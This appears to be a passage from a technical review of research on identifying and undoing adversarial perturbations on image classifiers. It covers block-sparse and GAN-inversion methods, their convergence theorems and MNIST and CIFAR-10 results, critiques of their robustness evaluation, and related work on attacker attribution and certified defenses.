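Handwritten digits fit the model less well than faces. The MNIST dictionaries held 200 columns per block, for a total of 2,000 clean images and 6,000 attacks. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so if these columns can rebuild an image, they can do so in infinitely many ways. The method relies on the penalties to select the right one.

Thaker and colleagues compared the method with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. One network was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, and others were trained on all three types using one of three strategies. Tramèr and Boneh had proposed two of these, MAX, which uses the most damaging attack on each image, and AVG, which uses all of them. Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed the third, multi steepest descent (MSD), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019). At each step of the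 attack, MSD computes a move of each type and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

| MNIST images | Attacked network | ℓ∞-trained | MSD | BSC | SBSC | SBSC+CNN | Attack type (SBSAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.99% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 92% | 94% | 99% | – |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 0.03% | 90.3% | 62.7% | 54% | 77.27% | 76.83% | 73.2% |
| ℓ2 PGD | 44.13% | 68.8% | 70.2% | 76% | 85.34% | 85.17% | 46% |
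| ℓ1 PGD | 41.98% | 61.8% | 70.4% | 75% | 85.97% | 85.85% | 36.6% |
| PGD average | 28.71% | 73.63% | 67.76% | 68.33% | 82.82% | 82.61% | 51.93% |
| MIM (ℓ∞) | 0.02% | 92.3% | 71.0% | 59.5% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| C–W (ℓ2) | 0% | 79.6% | 74.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| DDN (ℓ2) | 0% | 63.9% | 69.5% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 87.1% | 57.8% |

Thaker and colleagues claim an improvement of about 15 points over the best adversarial training against several attack types, which is the gap between the averages for SBSC and MSD. The ℓ∞-trained network has a higher average than MSD, and SBSC leads it by only 9 points. Averages can overstate robustness, though, because an attacker can choose whichever attack type works best, and Tramèr and Boneh consider the worst case more appropriate for security. In the worst case among the three PGD attacks, SBSC scores 77.27%, against 61.8% for the ℓ∞-trained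 network and 62.7% for MSD, so its lead is again about 15 points.

In exchange, SBSC is less accurate on clean digits, at 94% compared with about 99% for the networks. SBSC+CNN avoids this loss, which casts doubt on the model. For at least 5% of clean digits, SBSC must have chosen the wrong class, and the network then recognized the right digit in an image built entirely from examples of the wrong one. A weighted sum of 200 handwritten 9s can evidently look like a 4, so the blocks do not separate digits as cleanly as the theory requires.

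Attack classification on digits was well above chance for ℓ∞ attacks and close to chance for ℓ1. Thaker and colleagues do not report which types the method confused. Tramèr and Boneh's attack spreads its changes over many pixels, which may make ℓ1 perturbations harder to tell from the other types.

The last three attacks in the table are the momentum iterative method (MIM), the Carlini–Wagner attack (C–W) and decoupled direction and norm (DDN). None of them was in the dictionary, which contained only PGD perturbations. SBSAD identified their norms more often than it did for PGD attacks with the same norms. Its averages for the unseen attacks (65.73%) and the PGD attacks (51.93%) are not comparable, because none of the unseen attacks was an ℓ1 attack. The attack dictionary did not help recover the digit under C–W and DDN, where BSC did slightly better than SBSC.

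In the appendix, Thaker and colleagues varied the strength of the test attacks while keeping the dictionaries fixed. As the attacks grew stronger, the method became better at identifying their type but worse at recovering the digit, because a larger perturbation is easier to identify but also hides more of the image. Thaker and colleagues suggest this trade-off as one reason why SBSC is weaker than the ℓ∞-trained network against ℓ∞ attacks, which were the easiest to identify but left the digit hardest to recover. The attack budgets are consistent with this explanation, since an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on 784 pixels allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, while the ℓ2 attacks could not exceed 2.

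### Robustness and adaptive attacks

The comparison with adversarial training has a more serious problem, because Thaker and colleagues computed the attacks on SBSC from the gradients of the original, undefended network, while the adversarially trained networks faced attacks computed from their own gradients. All 36 accuracies under attack for the adversarially trained networks match, to the decimal, those that Maini and colleagues had published for a different convolutional network. The 2022 paper uses the same step sizes and iteration counts as Maini and colleagues, but does not mention their ten random restarts. Maini and colleagues had found that restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10% across all their models.

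The C–W and DDN attacks reduced the original network's accuracy to 0%, but BSC, which has no model of attacks, still classified about 89% of those images correctly, compared with 92% of clean ones. On the PGD attacks, BSC's average accuracy was slightly higher than MSD's. The attacks were not aimed at BSC, so these results mainly show that perturbations designed to fool a neural network do not fool a very different kind of classifier as easily.

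Measuring SBSC's resistance would require an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the dictionaries and the algorithm and looks for a perturbation that changes SBSC's answer. Thaker and colleagues did not test one. SBSC might hold up well, but its 82.82% accuracy cannot establish that because the attacks were on another classifier.

The ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy against ℓ1 attacks dropped from 61.8% under PGD to 4.2% when Maini and colleagues added attacks that do not use gradients, and its accuracy against ℓ2 attacks fell to 13.6%. They attribute such failures to masked gradients: the network's gradients no longer point toward the most damaging perturbations, so PGD fails to find them. The 9-point gap between SBSC and the ℓ∞-trained network is therefore measured against a baseline that is much weaker than its PGD score suggests. MSD was much more robust, with 58.4% accuracy against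 all of their attacks combined.

The 2022 tests fall short of current guidance on evaluation. NIST (2025), the U.S. standards agency, advises researchers who propose a mitigation to try to break it themselves, since new mitigations often look powerful until someone tries an unforeseen kind of attack. It also recommends measuring robustness and clean accuracy together. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists mismatched models and uneven computing budgets among the flaws that create a false sense of security. The 2022 comparison has the first flaw and, because of the restarts, possibly the second. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that robustness to small ℓp perturbations remains largely unsolved and that many evaluations of defenses still lack rigor.

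Thaker and colleagues partly answer the objection. They describe their approach as a way to classify attacks and separate them from the signal, and write that it is "not primarily a defense". The tests are reasonably realistic for an investigator who examines an image after an attack on an ordinary network, because the attacker had no reason to think about block-sparse recovery. But Thaker and colleagues are not consistent about whether the method is mainly a defense. In the same paper they claim to improve on the state of the art in defense, and on their ICML slides they present the MNIST results as evidence of effectiveness "as a defense against a union of different attacks."

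Even for attribution alone, the answer is of limited use because attackers may disguise the attack type. Tramèr and Boneh had already studied perturbations that blend two types, but the 2022 model assumes a single type per image, so SBSAD would have to give a blended attack one label.

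## From 2023: a generative model of clean images, and later work

In the 2022 model, any weighted sum of a class's training images counts as an image of that class. This doesn't hold for photographs of objects. For example, averaging a photograph of a cat facing left with one of a cat facing right gives a double exposure. Adding more training images makes the model worse in one respect, because with enough of them the weighted sums include almost any picture, even noise, and no longer distinguish one class from another.

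Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, gave up the linear model of images for this reason and kept the linear model of attacks. In place of D_s c_s they use the output of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a code, into an image, and the other network tries to tell generated images from real ones. After training, the images G(z) form a curved surface inside the space of all possible images. The new model is

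x′ = G(z) + D_a c_a,

where D_a is the same attack dictionary as in 2022.

### Alternating between the image and the attack

The task is now to find a code and a set of attack weights that together explain the image:

minimize ½‖x′ − G(z) − D_a c_a‖₂² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖c_a(i, j)‖₂.

If the attack were known, this would be ordinary GAN inversion, the search for the code that reproduces a given image. If the code were known, it would be the convex block-sparse problem of 2022. The joint problem is not convex, because G is a neural network. The algorithm alternates between the two halves:

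1. Hold the attack weights fixed and move z a short distance η down the gradient of the mismatch, so that G(z) comes closer to x′ − D_a c_a.
2. Hold the code fixed and take a gradient step on c_a, then apply a proximal step, which shortens every block of c_a by ηλ and sets to zero any block shorter than that.

With ηλ = 1, the proximal step shrinks a block (3, 4), which has length 5, to (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4. It sets a block (0.3, 0.4) to zero. After many rounds, the only blocks left are those that reduce the mismatch enough to offset the shrinkage, and they indicate the attack type. The generator has no blocks, so the class has to come from the rebuilt image G(z).

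### Two convergence theorems

Thaker and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their gradient method does not stall far from a solution, as such methods can on nonconvex problems. Under those conditions and without the penalty (λ = 0), Theorem 3 guarantees that the successive values of z and c_a converge linearly to a pair (z*, c_a*) that fits x′ exactly. Linear convergence means that each round multiplies the error by at most some fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the error falls to a tenth of its initial value in 22 rounds.

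The main assumption is a local error bound. Near the solution, there must be a constant μ > 0 such that

‖gradient of the mismatch‖₂ ≥ μ × (distance to the solution).

This rules out nearly flat regions away from the solution. For a single variable w with its solution at zero, the function w² satisfies the bound because its gradient has size 2|w|. The function w⁴ violates it because its gradient has size 4|w|³, which shrinks much faster than the distance to zero, so gradient descent becomes very slow near the solution.

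A long gradient is no help if it points the wrong way, so the theorem also limits how far the mismatch may curve downward. Let ρ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives and −ε the smallest. (For these derivatives to exist, the generator needs smooth activation functions, which excludes plain ReLU.) The theorem requires μ to be large compared with √(ρε). A simplified calculation, which moves z and c_a together, gives the reason. One gradient step of size η multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most

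1 + ηε − η(1/ρ − η)μ².

The term with ε is the harm that downward curvature can do, and the term with μ² is the progress that the error bound guarantees. For small steps, the progress exceeds the harm only if μ² > ρε.

The guarantee is deterministic, so it does not assume that the generator's weights are random, and those of a trained network are not. To see whether the error bound is plausible for non-random weights, Thaker and colleagues ran a synthetic test on one such generator and measured an average μ of 0.013. The theorem requires more than a positive μ. If ρ were 1, the calculation above would allow downward curvature of only about 0.00017. The bound also has to hold throughout the neighborhood of the solution, and μ could be much smaller at some points than the average.

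Theorem 3 cannot apply to an attack dictionary of the size used for MNIST in 2022, which has 6,000 columns for images of 784 pixels. At least 5,216 independent combinations of those columns equal zero. Adding the coefficients of any such combination to the true weights changes the weights but not D_a c_a, so the mismatch and its gradient remain zero. The error bound would then require zero to be at least μ times a positive distance. An appendix lemma assumes that the smallest singular value of D_a is positive. If this assumption is meant to exclude such combinations, the dictionary can have no more columns than the image has pixels.

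Without the penalty, weights that start at zero would move toward the exact solution with the smallest Euclidean length. That solution usually spreads over all 30 blocks, so it does not identify the attack type.

Theorem 5 restores the penalty and makes a weaker claim, proving linear convergence to the minimum for the objective value but not for the weights. It assumes a condition of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz type. Wherever the objective is above its minimum, the steps available to the algorithm must be large enough to close a fixed share of the gap. Many solutions may share the minimum, so a wide dictionary is not an obstacle in itself. In the main text, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ/(2ρ) per round, where μ is now the constant in this condition. The appendix gives the factor as 1 − μ/ρ, which changes the predicted speed but not the conclusion that the objective value converges linearly.

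### Why the best solution can name the wrong attack

The 2023 theorems show that the algorithm reaches a minimum, but they don't imply that it finds the right attack type. The 2022 theorems, by contrast, give conditions under which the correct blocks have the lowest objective value.

A two-pixel example shows how the global optimum can identify the wrong attack type. The generator produces the points of a circle, G(z) = (cos z, sin z), and the dictionary holds one attack of each of two types, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The clean image is (1, 0), and the attacker adds 0.2 of the second attack, so x′ = (1, 0.2). The true explanation therefore has a weight of 0.2. But the generator can also produce (0.98, 0.2), and adding only 0.02 of the *first* attack to that gives x′. With a small λ, this second explanation is the global optimum, so an algorithm that converges to it will return the wrong type.

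The error arises because the perturbation points along the circle of clean images, so the generator fits it as part of the clean image. A more flexible generator describes real photographs better but can also fit more perturbations this way. Ruling this out would require conditions on the angle between the generator's surface and the attack blocks, like those in Theorem 5.5 of the 2022 paper for flat subspaces.

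### Results on clothing and photographs

In experiments, the new method identified the attack type more often than the 2022 method on all three datasets:

| Dataset | 2022 method | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 51.93% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 33.33% | 49.66% |
| CIFAR-10 (color photographs) | 37.66% | 56% |

These are averages over the three attack types. On Fashion-MNIST, the old method did no better than guessing, with exactly the score it would get by giving every image the same label. The new method is still wrong half the time on that dataset. The gain on digits is large. Because the attack dictionary plays the same role in both methods, this gain suggests that the poor model of clean images caused many of the 2022 errors.

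In signal classification on CIFAR-10, the new method found the correct class for 78% of attacked photographs and the old one for 17%. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The test used 100 images, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, but the difference between the methods is far larger than that. The old method's linear model was close to useless on photographs, as Thaker and colleagues had argued it would be.

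The new method did worse on ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, identifying 44% of them against 63% for the old one. But the old method averaged only 37.66% across the three attack types, so it must have scored about 25% on the other two, which is below chance. It may have reached 63% on ℓ1 by labeling a great many attacks ℓ1. The new method averaged about 62% on the other two types.

Thaker and colleagues suspect that the attack dictionary does not fit the WideResNet, the large convolutional network they attacked on CIFAR-10. This is plausible, because a large network may have very small linear regions. A better generator would not fix this mismatch between the dictionary and the network.

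The 2023 paper seems to have received less attention than its predecessor. Thaker's *Curriculum Vitae*, whose latest entries are from 2024, still lists it as "In Submission". The bibliography site ML Anthology has conference papers by Thaker up to 2025, but not this one.

### Learned methods from other groups

Like Souri and colleagues, other researchers funded by DARPA's RED program trained networks to undo attacks. In *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained a denoiser on attacked ImageNet photographs. They first trained it to match the clean image pixel by pixel, but the attacked network then gave the same answer as for the clean image on only 42.8% of the denoised images.

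To solve this, they added a classifier to the training. It should respond to the cleaned image as it does to the clean one, and to the clean image plus the estimated perturbation as it does to the attacked one. This raised the share of restored answers to 85.71%, although the average pixel error rose from 9.32 to 13.04. Denoised Smoothing, an earlier denoiser, restored slightly more answers (86.64%), but its estimated perturbations reproduced the attacked prediction less often (72.47% versus 80.43%).

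So a reconstruction can be closer in pixels and still miss what the attacker did. The GAN method may have the same problem, since its objective measures the mismatch only in pixels. When Gong and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, the share of restored answers dropped to 36.29%.

Some of the same researchers then studied what an attack reveals about the network it was computed on. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) built 135 image classifiers that differed in architecture (one of five), kernel size (how large a patch of the image each filter covers), activation function and the share of weights set to zero. They attacked the classifiers with seven methods and trained a small network to infer these properties from the resulting attacks.

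For ℓ∞ PGD attacks on one architecture, with three options for each remaining property, accuracy averaged 66.62% from the attacked images, 83.2% from perturbations estimated by a denoiser, and 95.07% from the true perturbations. Souri and colleagues had found the same pattern when classifying attack algorithms. The method works poorly on attacks that barely use the network's internals. For Square Attack, which relies on random search, accuracy was 44.37% even from the true perturbations.

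Vidal's group could use such a method, because their attack dictionary requires gradients from the network that the attacker used. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and uses it against another, so a dictionary built from the second network may be wrong. Yao and colleagues showed that their classifier can often identify properties of the first network, but the attacks that transfer most easily were also the hardest to trace, because the networks' gradients were so similar.

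Yao's doctoral dissertation, *Reverse Engineer of Deceptions* (2025), presents the denoiser and the model-parsing work as parts of one research program. It adds chapters on poisoned training data for image generators and on removing harmful knowledge from vision-language models. Yao uses "reverse engineering" broadly, and the later chapters have little to do with recovering a perturbation from an image.

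### How much an attack can reveal

In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) directly criticized the 2022 approach. They write that existing methods are usually tailored to ℓp attacks and depend on strong assumptions about how the attacker optimizes, citing Thaker and colleagues for the second point. They instead describe an attacker by what the attacker believes about the model, which changes the attacker can make, and what the attacker wants.

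Their main theorem is that, for linear models, an attack does not determine these parts. Even if an analyst knows two of them, some choice of the third will make the observed attack optimal. For example, suppose an attacker changes two features by equal amounts. The attacker may believe that both features matter equally and find them equally easy to change, or may believe that the first matters twice as much but find it twice as hard to change. The best attack is the same in both cases.

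The theorem is somewhat broader than its proof. The part about the attacker's goal assumes an invertible model matrix, which requires as many outputs as inputs, and ordinary classifiers do not have that. The two-feature example shows that the general point still holds.

The result from Choi and colleagues is compatible with the 2022 guarantees. Thaker and colleagues assume a known network and a known goal, and ask only which of three norms the attacker limited. Choi and colleagues allow a continuous family of limits, so the analyst has many more candidates to distinguish. Their result shows how much the certainty of the 2022 theorems depends on having only three candidates. However, they give the analyst the clean input alongside each attack, and recovering that input is half of the problem Vidal's group set out to solve.

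In experiments on linear models, Choi and colleagues could reproduce observed attacks almost perfectly even though the attacker they inferred was further from the truth than their initial guess. With models that were quadratic in the input, they could recover the attacker's goal and abilities on synthetic data by combining many attacks on different inputs, but they could recover the attacker's beliefs only partly. A mistaken profile is not good enough for attribution, but it may be for defense. Where knowing the true attacker measurably improved a defense, training against the inferred one usually gave about 90% to 100% of the same benefit.

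### The authors' later research

Thaker moved from attacks to image restoration, which recovers a clean image from a blurred or incomplete one. This is an inverse problem of the same form as the 2023 model, in which a trained generator describes clean images and the damage is modeled separately. *Frequency-Guided Posterior Sampling for Diffusion-Based Image Restoration* (2025), written with Abhishek Goyal and Vidal, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step and has largely replaced GANs. The damage is not designed to deceive, so there is no attack type to identify.

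Both researchers have also worked on language models, according to the list in ML Anthology. PaCE (2024) uses sparse coding to split a language model's internal activations into benign and undesirable concepts, then removes the undesirable ones. This clearly resembles separating D_s c_s from D_a c_a. SECA (2025) is an attack that looks for rewordings of a prompt that keep its meaning but cause the model to state falsehoods.

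Vidal also studied the more basic question of whether adversarial attacks are inevitable. Several impossibility theorems had suggested that every classifier must be vulnerable. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that these theorems assume data spread too evenly over the space of possible inputs. People recognize objects despite small perturbations, so something about natural images must make robustness possible.

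They argue that it is concentration. Their first theorem states that if a classifier errs on at most a fraction δ of inputs under perturbations of Euclidean length ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability inside a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C depends on the classifier. The proof uses the fact that trimming a thin layer from a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball by 1% in 784 dimensions leaves about 0.04% of the volume. An image is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, so the safe images must fit into the small volume left after trimming a layer of thickness ε from that region.

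Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes concentrate on sets that are mostly more than 2ε apart, but they do not give a general way to find that classifier. Concentration alone is not sufficient, because two classes might concentrate in the same place.

For a practical case, Pal and colleagues return to modeling each class as a low-dimensional linear subspace, three months after the GAN paper rejected that model for complex data. With it they obtain a certified defense, which comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated region can change the classifier's answer. The region is a polyhedron whose shape depends on selected training images, so it can extend much further in some directions than in others. On MNIST, this defense and randomized smoothing, a standard certification method, each cover some perturbations that the other does not, so they combine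 the two.

A certificate covers attackers who know the defense, a case the 2022 experiments never tested, but it does not identify the attack. Pal, Sulam and Vidal conclude from their theorems that classifiers should be designed for the small regions where images actually lie, and they suggest that this may explain why some existing robust classifiers work.
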